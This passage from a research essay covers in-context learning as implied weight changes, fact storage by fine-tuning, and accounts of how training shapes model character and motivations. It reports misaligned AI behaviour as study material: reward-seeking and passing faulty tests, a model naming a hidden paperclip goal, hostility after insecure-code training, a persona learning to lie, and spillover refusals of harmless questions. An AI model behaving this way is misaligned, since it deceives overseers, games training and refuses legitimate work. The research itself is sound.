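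Adding (2, 5) to W would work just as well, since the second entry of a is zero. Dherin and colleagues prove that their formula gives the smallest change that works, measured by the sum of its squared entries. Their formula is the ROME formula with C set to the identity, a as the key and W(a + d) as the desired output. Most transformers also add the attention output directly to the block's output, bypassing W. Adding d to the final biases reproduces this part of the context's effect and works like a steering vector.

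Innocenti and Achour (December 2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to every token position and every block, including the layer normalization that standard transformers use to rescale activations. Each position needs its own weight change. They checked the formula only on small transformers trained for regression. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, covered models such as Gemma and Llama, which have no biases to change. For Gemma, they instead adjusted a vector that rescales the feed-forward layer's output, and a more general proof covers Llama. In one test, they prompted Gemma 3 for a Mars weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. With changed weights and no prompt, the model gave almost the same next-token probabilities as the original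 did with the prompt. But they had to calculate new weights for every token, each time starting by running the original model on the full prompt.

### What the rewriting explains

The formula works for any d and any nonzero a, so it applies to useless prompts as well as helpful ones. Dherin and colleagues point out that it holds even for a network with random, untrained weights. In Innocenti and Achour's version, a change to the weights can make the block produce one token's output when given a different token. The formula therefore can't explain why good examples help a model, or why a trained model uses them better than an untrained one.

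The implied change also depends on the query. Suppose a second question after the same context has a = (0, 1) and d = (1, 0), so the correct output is 2. The matrix (3, 1) from the first question gives 1. The matrix (3, 2) gives the correct output for both questions. But if a third question has a = (1, 1) and the context doesn't affect it, the output should be 2, and this matrix gives 5. No single W reproduces the context's effect on all three questions, so the implied change is not a stored update that the model can apply to the next question.

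Dherin and colleagues also write the implied changes, token by token, as steps of gradient descent. They acknowledge that any sequence of changes can be written this way. If a step changes W by G, one can define a loss whose slope is −G/h, so that a gradient descent step of size h changes W by G. Because this loss is constructed from the change itself, it need not measure how well the model performs any task.

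Describing the context's effect as a weight change is more informative for linear attention, where the context contributes the same matrix for every query. This matrix is made of activations: it is the sum, over tokens, of the outer product of each token's value and key. Dherin and colleagues show that, with suitable weights and regression examples, the implied weight change amounts to one step of gradient descent on all the examples. According to *When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026), the context in ordinary attention can still be written as a weight update, but the step sizes depend on the query.

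Dherin and colleagues also took a transformer trained on regression problems and compared the weight changes implied by a growing list of examples with real SGD updates on the same examples. The two lowered the test loss in similar ways and pointed in similar directions, which the identity alone doesn't guarantee. When they replaced attention with a recurrent layer, which processes tokens one after another, the implied changes became unstable instead of shrinking as examples accumulated. The identity holds for both kinds of layer, so it can't explain why attention is better at in-context learning.

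They also fitted one fixed weight change to as many as 100 queries that followed the same context. With more queries, this "thought patch" better reproduced the context's effect on new queries. Such a patch is much closer to a stored lesson, but they tested it only on a one-layer regression model, and someone has to compute it and add it to the weights.

### Real gradient steps while reading

*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, 2026) compared context with real weight updates. The models read long documents in chunks of 128 tokens, or 256 for the diffusion models and for court opinions, with only about the last 2,000 tokens in context. After recording the loss on each chunk, Saka took one gradient step on it, changing only the output matrices of the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network. Saka restored the original weights before the next document.

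| Type of model | Models | Reduction in loss on books |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, Gemma-4-E4B | 5% to 8% |
| Mostly linear attention | Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.8-27B | under 1% |
| Diffusion, which fills in masked tokens | Nemotron-Diffusion-8B, DiffusionGemma-26B | 8% and 20% |

Saka explains the second row by noting that the linear-attention layers already update a matrix at every token, using a rule much like a gradient step, so a real gradient step has little to add. This fits the algebra, but the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models are separate releases and may differ in other ways. The diffusion models use a different loss, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the others.

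On 20 books, a few small weight updates lowered Qwen3-1.7B's loss from 3.093 to 2.922. Keeping the weights fixed and giving the model 16 times as much context, 32,000 tokens, lowered it only to 3.091.

The result was the opposite when the model had to find particular information in a document. On a 4,000-token retrieval test, Qwen3-4B scored 84% with the whole document in view and 32% with only the last part. Updating the weights on the whole document first gave 31%. Saka found the same pattern on other retrieval tests and concluded that the updates had adapted the model to the document's style and vocabulary. That makes most upcoming words a little easier to predict, but it doesn't help the model answer a question about one sentence.

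### Storing a fact or a conclusion

Saka then tried two ways of storing specific things in the weights. The first was to train on a statement with the ordinary next-token loss. After 20 passes, Qwen3.8-27B could answer reworded questions about 78% of 100 new facts when the questions had the same plain question-and-answer layout as the training text. In the chat format, it could answer questions about 30% of them, compared with 80% when the fact was in the prompt.

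The second way, called context distillation, trains the model on the answers it gives when the information is in its prompt. Saka gave the model a rule about sets of three integers, recorded its judgments on new cases, and then trained it to make the same judgments without the rule in the prompt. The table shows how well Qwen3-8B separated cases that fit the rule from cases that did not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

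| How the model received the rule | Games | Score | Score with the rule in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token training on the rule's text | 30 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Training on its own judgments | 100 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

After next-token training, the model could recite the rule perfectly but not apply it. Distillation resembles fitting a thought patch, since the goal of both is a single weight change that reproduces the effect of a context across many queries.

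Saka also reports that storing facts by next-token training damaged mathematical reasoning, while distillation did not. Qwen3-4B's score on GSM8K fell from 86.5% to 48.5% after training on 30 facts, though 24 of the 38 points were lost on answers that left out the required marker. The comparison is uneven because the distillation test stored a single rule in the larger Qwen3-8B.

### The same information, prompted or trained in

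Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. The model answered reversed questions about the fictional celebrities from the reversal-curse experiments almost perfectly when the training sentences were in its prompt, but was almost always wrong after fine-tuning on those sentences.

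Prompting also did better on syllogisms, such as inferring from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuned models did somewhat better than chance, perhaps because word associations alone are enough for some syllogisms. Prompting's advantage was smaller on a large set of facts about 110 invented categories modelled on real animals and objects. Fine-tuned models sometimes got reversals right on this set, possibly because related facts supported the same answer. When the training data gave only a category's parent and the model had to infer everything else, prompting hardly helped.

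Lampinen and colleagues narrowed the gap by putting the training documents in a model's prompt and having it write rephrasings, reversals and further inferences. Fine-tuning on these together with the original documents often worked better than prompting. As in Saka's experiment, training worked better when the data included examples of how to use the information as well as the information itself.

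In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on facts such as which protein an embryo expresses and which drug targets that protein. The models recalled at least 97% of the individual facts, but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of questions that required combining two of them.

Dai and colleagues then copied the activations for the entity in the question from one layer to another within the same model. With the best choice of layers, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the biomedical chains rose from 12% to 50%. This is an upper limit, since choosing the best layers requires knowing the right answer. But the copied activations contained no new information, so many of the failures seem to occur because a fact becomes available in layers where the model can't use it for the next step. Training the middle layers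 to match later ones improved chaining in all four models tested, without copying at test time.

Chlon and Huang put prompting and fine-tuning on one scale, the number of bits each saves when the model predicts the answers to new questions. For both, they prove that

average bits saved = information stored about the answer + prior repair − decoding loss

Prior repair is the gain from learning what answers look like in general, and decoding loss is the gain missed by not fully using what is stored. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be the answer, and a model at first gives each a probability of 1/8. A prompt that only shows the format can raise both to 1/2, a gain of 2 bits. A prompt that also contains the answer can add a third bit, but the model loses that bit in decoding if it ignores the answer.

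Prior repair explains why examples with random labels still improve a model's answers, an odd finding that Chlon and Huang cite. Saka's gains on books also look like prior repair. A rule that a model can recite but not apply is a clear case of decoding loss.

Neither learning from context nor training on the same data is better in general. Chlon and Huang compared a model of each kind at predicting air pressure around aircraft wing sections. The trained model did better in every run with 128 example designs, but the in-context learner did better in two of three runs with 32.

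## When calling learning parameter change explains something

Training on insecure code and training on secure code both change a model's parameters, but only the insecure code makes the model hostile to people. "Learning is parameter change" is true of both runs, so it can't explain why the resulting models behave differently. An explanation has to identify something that differed between the runs and show that the behaviour depended on it.

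Researchers look for that difference in the parts of the trained network, in its training procedure, in the character the model has learned to play, or in how reward favours some behaviours over others. We can judge each explanation by what it predicts, which interventions it justifies and what result would refute it.

### Parts of the network

On the mechanism account, weights explain a behaviour once researchers have split them into parts and can predict the effect of removing or altering one. Vigouroux and Sharkey's swap of the numpy and pandas completions is a good example, because researchers could not have predicted it from a record of which weights moved during training.

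The account justifies editing or deleting parts of the weights, for example to remove dangerous knowledge. It fails for a particular behaviour if deleting the part thought to produce it leaves the behaviour intact or damages unrelated ones. But a single failure may only mean that someone split the weights badly. Refuting the account in general would take evidence that no small set of parts predicts how a large model responds to interventions, and nobody has settled whether that is true for models of the size people use.

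Even a full description of how the modular-addition network adds does not explain why training produced that method.

### The recipe and its results

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that researchers understand the training procedure far better than the weights it produces. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can learn that code and modify it sensibly. Anyone can inspect the trained network's millions of weights, but nobody can explain how they distinguish a cat from a dog except by pointing to the arithmetic.

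They think the weights are hard to understand because they are hard to compress. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to play it without losing. Nobody has found a short list of rules for playing Go well, and any short list leaves out a lot that would improve play. Everyday knowledge should be even harder to compress, because so much of it is arbitrary. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. No principle implies these facts, so a network that knows them has to store them. At the time, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and people couldn't understand even the compressed versions.

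The training account is also useful in practice because it justifies interventions on the data, the objective and the optimizer. Someone who knows the learning rule, the architecture and the loss can build variants of a trained image classifier for new tasks, whereas someone who knew nothing about training could use the classifier for its original task and little else.

But a network can store a lot of arbitrary information and still use a compact method. The modular-addition network has roughly 227,000 parameters, and a trigonometric formula with five frequencies describes most of what it does. Lillicrap and Kording would count a description as understanding if it let people write a working network without training one. The addition formula nearly meets that test. They expect simple domains to be understandable, so this example doesn't refute them. A language model handles both simple and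 complex domains, and their argument applies much better to its stock of facts than to its arithmetic.

A more serious difficulty is that someone can understand a recipe without knowing what it will produce. The insecure-code experiment had an explicit recipe, yet its result surprised experts. Adding detail to the recipe can help, but makes it less compact. For instance, predicting which frequency a neuron in an addition network will use requires that neuron's random starting weights as well as the code.

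Simon and colleagues want laws of training that explain how a training recipe produces its result. They call this theory learning mechanics, and they see its beginnings in simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, in limits such as infinite width, in simple empirical laws, in methods that separate the effects of settings like the learning rate, and in regularities that many different networks share. They think the theory should make quantitative predictions that experiments can check, and should come with a statement of where it stops applying. They compare it to physics, and the study of mechanisms inside networks to biology.

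The comparison with physics suggests a theory of averages, like the laws that relate a gas's temperature and pressure without tracking individual atoms. Lillicrap and Kording had warned against this analogy for brains, because atoms of a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry effects of everything since birth. Their warning is compatible with the position of Simon and colleagues, because it concerned compact models of how a brain performs complex tasks, while Simon and colleagues mainly seek laws for how training proceeds.

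Laws about averages can still miss what people most want to know. Suppose a model's loss is an average over a million tokens, and further training lowers the probability of one correct token from 90% to 1%. The average loss rises by only 0.0000045. If that token is the dose of a medicine, the change matters, but no law about average loss would reveal it. The training account would be doubtful as a general explanation if runs that matched on every quantity in its laws regularly behaved differently. Altaf's two DPO runs show how this could happen. Their updates had nearly the same size and shape but different effects, and a law based only on size and shape would leave out the difference in their training data.

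### The character a model plays

The character account describes a model in the terms people use for one another, such as traits, goals and beliefs. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic set it out in *The Persona Selection Model* and credit earlier writers with the general idea. On this account, a model has to simulate the people and fictional characters in text to predict it well, so pretraining produces a large repertoire of characters. Post-training, the fine-tuning that turns the model into a product, then draws out one character, the Assistant, and refines it.

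This gives a rule for predicting what a training example will teach. Given a prompt x and an answer y, one asks what sort of character would answer x with y. Training on the pair should make the Assistant more like that character. A strict version treats fine-tuning as an application of Bayes' rule:

new probability of a character ∝ old probability × probability that this character would answer x with y

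Suppose the Assistant starts with a 98% probability of being careful and honest and a 2% probability of being malicious. An honest character writes insecure code unasked 1% of the time, and a malicious one does so 50% of the time. After one insecure answer, the probability of malice is about 50%, and after two it is 98%. If the user had asked for insecure code and both characters would comply 90% of the time, the probability of malice would stay at 2%. The code would then be no evidence about the Assistant's character, which would explain why inoculation works.

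Marks and colleagues also cite work by Berglund and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although the fine-tuning data included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Another model learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as if the Assistant lived in the nineteenth century.

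Some behaviour is hard to explain as something post-training rewarded. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. In another test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model went on to name the goal as making paperclips. This is a common goal for AIs in stories about AI takeover, and it is very unlikely that anything in Claude's training encouraged it.

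Lu and colleagues found further evidence in models' activations, where one direction separates the Assistant from other characters. Pushing activations away from the Assistant along this direction seemed to make models stop identifying as an AI. The same direction exists in the pretrained versions of these models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional humans. There would be no reason to expect this if post-training had built the Assistant from scratch.

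The account gives developers a reason to choose training answers by what they imply about the speaker. For example, developers who want a model to keep its instructions confidential can train it to say that it can't disclose them. Training it to say that it doesn't know them would teach it to lie. Marks and colleagues also recommend adding stories about admirable AIs to the training data. Tice and colleagues tested a version of this in 2026 and found that more descriptions of good AI behaviour in pretraining produced better-behaved assistants, while more descriptions of bad behaviour produced worse-behaved ones.

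The Bayesian version is too simple. In the example above, two insecure answers made malice almost certain, but after training on thousands of them, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only about 20% of the selected questions. Careless programmers also write insecure code and are presumably more common in ordinary text than malicious ones, so the prediction depends on starting probabilities that nobody has measured. Marks and colleagues also think the strict version is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

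They also consider mistakes that no person would make. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect, then said it was correct and apologised. They attribute such errors to the model's limited ability to portray the character, just as a character in a story may say that water boils at 50°C because the author doesn't know better. This is plausible for the sum, but the account would be unfalsifiable if every unhuman behaviour could be attributed to poor portrayal. They do say that text with some purpose other than portraying the character would count against the account, as when an author hides a coded message in the numbers a character mentions.

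Subliminal learning is harder for the account to explain than the cases its proponents discuss. A reader can't tell from a list of numbers that its writer loves owls, so asking what sort of character would write the list doesn't predict what the student learns. The account also doesn't explain why the trait would transfer best when teacher and student start from the same weights. If the model can detect a character that people can't, the account still has to explain why other models mostly fail to detect it.

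### How much the character accounts for

Even if the Assistant is a character, other parts of the model might have aims of their own. Marks and colleagues leave this open and describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the model is an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. At the other, the model is like an operating system that the Assistant runs on, and only the Assistant has goals.

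In an intermediate case, post-training might add a simple router that chooses among characters. If developers reward the model for keeping users engaged, the router could learn to switch to whichever character holds each user's attention. The whole system would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a probability problem and a request for help with mass poisoning. The message was the user's, so the model wasn't writing as the Assistant. When heads meant the probability problem, it continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, it systematically favoured the outcome that led to the task Claude prefers, while the pretrained model usually treated the two outcomes about equally.

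So the Assistant's preferences affect text that other characters are supposed to produce. The model itself might have acquired the preferences, or the Assistant's traits might have spread to every character the model simulates. The experiment rules out the view that post-trained models are still pure predictors of text, but it doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Marks and colleagues think the character account could become less complete as developers do more post-training, though they had not noticed this during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

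### What reward reinforces

The selection account starts from how reinforcement learning uses reward. In its simplest form, the update after a response is

change in parameters = η × (reward − average reward) × gradient of log π(response)

The reward is only a multiplier here. It strengthens or weakens the computations that produced the response, and the model may never receive the number as an input or represent it at all. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner concluded that a trained model need not aim for reward any more than it aims for anything else that happened to accompany the rewarded actions.

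*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. The two-weight network shows how this can happen. A positive output means running right. The first input is 1 when the coin is on the right and −1 when it is on the left. The second input is always 2 and signals that the level continues to the right. In training the input is always (1, 2), so weights that start at zero grow along (1, 2). If they reach (1, 2) and someone then moves the coin to the left, the input is (−1, 2) and the output is 3, so the agent still runs right. If the coin signal had strength 2 and the level signal had strength 1, the weights would grow along (2, 1).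 Once they reached (2, 1), moving the coin to the left would make the input (−2, 1) and the output −3, so the agent would go to the coin. The training rewards are the same in both cases, and the behaviour differs because a different signal was stronger from the start.

The behavioral selection model, which concerns "cognitive patterns", generalises this reasoning. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes a definition of these patterns as computations within an AI that influence its actions. A pattern's influence is how much the actions would change without it. Predicting which patterns will become influential requires estimating how far each one leads to behaviour that makes training strengthen it, and how likely it was at the start.

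Suppose a developer rewards a model for passing coding tests, and one of the tests contains a mistake. A model that tries to write correct code loses reward on that test. A model keeps full reward if it tries to pass tests, tries to get reward, or has some long-term aim and wants high reward so that developers will deploy it. The selection account predicts pressure against the intended motivation, writing correct code, but reward alone can't distinguish between the other three models, which might behave very differently once deployed. Developers could correct the faulty test, or tell the model during training that passing the tests is the goal, so that following instructions also earns full reward.

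*Fitness-Seekers*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, therefore treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that do equally well in training, with no special reason to expect it rather than the others. Redwood thinks it far from certain that any of them will arise.

The weakness of this account is that it depends on starting probabilities, so it can be made to fit either outcome. If a model becomes a reward-seeker, one can say that reward selected for it, and if it doesn't, one can say that reward-seeking was too unlikely at the start. The account also depends on what the model tries. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that a reward function can evaluate only the behaviour and motivations that the model explores. A way of cheating that the model never attempts earns no reward. Pretraining and the Assistant's character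 strongly affect what the model attempts, so predicting what reward will select may require the character account to predict what the model will try.

### Measuring selection

One way to make the account more testable is to put numbers on these quantities. *Physics of RL* does this with a toy model. It divides a model's responses into those that involve reasoning about how to get reward and those that don't. If p is the probability of such reasoning, r the average reward with it and q the average reward without it, then

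expected reward = p·r + (1 − p)·q

Training can raise this by increasing p, r or q. Suppose p = 0.01, r = 0.8 and q = 0.2, and gradient ascent adjusts the log-odds of each, where the log-odds of p are ln(p/(1 − p)). The push on the log-odds of p is

p(1 − p)(r − q) ≈ 0.006

and the push on the log-odds of q is

(1 − p)·q(1 − q) ≈ 0.158

Reasoning about reward works much better at first, but the model's ordinary skill at the task improves about 27 times as fast. Once q catches up with r, reasoning about reward no longer has an advantage and stops becoming more common.

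More varied training can reverse this outcome. Suppose the model trains on many environments, and the habit of reasoning about reward carries over between them while ordinary skills don't. The pushes on the habit then add up, and with 27 environments their total roughly equals the push on each ordinary skill. If p starts at 0.001 instead, this takes about 267 environments. *Physics of RL* finds the same kind of trade-off in simulations of full training, where rarer reward-seeking needs more diverse environments to become dominant. It predicts that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely, but only under assumptions that may not hold, including that the habit helps on average and carries over at least as well as ordinary skills. If researchers measured a model, found that both of these held, and then increased diversity without reward-seeking becoming more common,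 the toy model would be wrong.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers report that experiments on several models and training setups supported the framework. They argue that such measurements give researchers a shared basis for comparing and testing the qualitative arguments that now dominate the subject. They also argue that developers need to know which pressures produce a misaligned trait to deal with its source.

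The best way to change a trait depends on why it spread. If responses with the trait earn more reward, changing the reward may help. If it spread by spillover, as refusals of harmless questions did, separating harmful and harmless prompts inside the model may work better. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, similarly urges researchers to distinguish training that changes a model's actions from training that changes its motivations, and to be modest about how well anyone can predict changes in motivation.

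Motivations are hard to measure because different ones can produce the same actions. To separate them, Højmark and colleagues used invented documents to teach a model that its grader likes one thing and that another authority, such as the user or the law, likes something else. They did this with copies of the model from different points in its reinforcement learning, then checked whether later copies were more inclined to please the grader. vigji (2026) repeated the test in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* on Olmo 3, which has published copies from before and after this training, and did not find the effect. This result counts against the idea that such training always produces reward-seekers. It could also mean that the documents failed to give Olmo a firm belief about its grader, since implanted beliefs can be shallow.

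### Rivals and levels

These accounts can all be true of the same training run. The table applies them to the model that was trained on bad medical advice and then gave harmful answers on other subjects.

| Account | Why the harm spread | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | The update strengthened a direction that the existing weights already used for harmful answers in general | Why training chose that direction |
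| Training | The general solution reached a lower loss with a smaller change | Why pretraining made it the efficient one |
| Character | Someone who gives such advice is more likely to be malicious | Why malicious and not just bad at medicine |
| Selection | Narrow and general patterns both produced the bad advice, so how easily training could reach each one decided the outcome | How to measure that in advance |

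These answers differ mostly in their level of explanation, and some fill gaps in others, as the training account does for the mechanism account. The character account can use words like "malicious" without assuming that a separate group of weights stores malice. Egan defended talk of beliefs against the 1990 argument in much the same way.

Explanations conflict when they predict different results for the same test. Marks and colleagues describe a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the model to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Both would give the same answers in training and so earn the same reward.

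The two solutions should differ in other ways. If the model switches to Bob, it might also fail to answer a follow-up question about an ordinary event in 2023, whereas a lying Alice would answer it. Alice's denial, unlike Bob's, should also activate whatever the model uses to represent deception. It would be correct to say that the model has become dishonest only in Alice's case, and developers would need a different remedy for each. The character account supplies the hypotheses here, and tests of behaviour in new situations and of the network's parts can decide between them.

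This suggests that an explanation of learned behaviour should identify a difference between the actual training run and a similar one that would have produced different behaviour. Changing that one thing should change the behaviour, preferably in a situation the researchers didn't use to find the explanation. Researchers should also say beforehand which results would prove them wrong, because explanations in terms of characters or selection can be made to fit almost any result afterwards. Betley adds that concepts for describing language models are better if they help people understand, predict and align the models, and suggests that concepts matched to how training works are likely to do so.

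By these standards, parameter change is sometimes the explanation, because changing the parameters changes the result. If a model follows a rule in one conversation but not the next, while a fine-tuned copy follows it in both, the relevant difference is whether the rule was in the prompt or in the weights. Two one-unit networks with the same outputs responded differently to the same training step because their weights differed. A preference transferred through number lists much more strongly when teacher and student started from the same parameters.

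The parameters may not contain everything that training leaves behind. In Xu's experiment, the optimizer's running average of gradients affected what a student model learned later, even though the student's weights were the same at the start.
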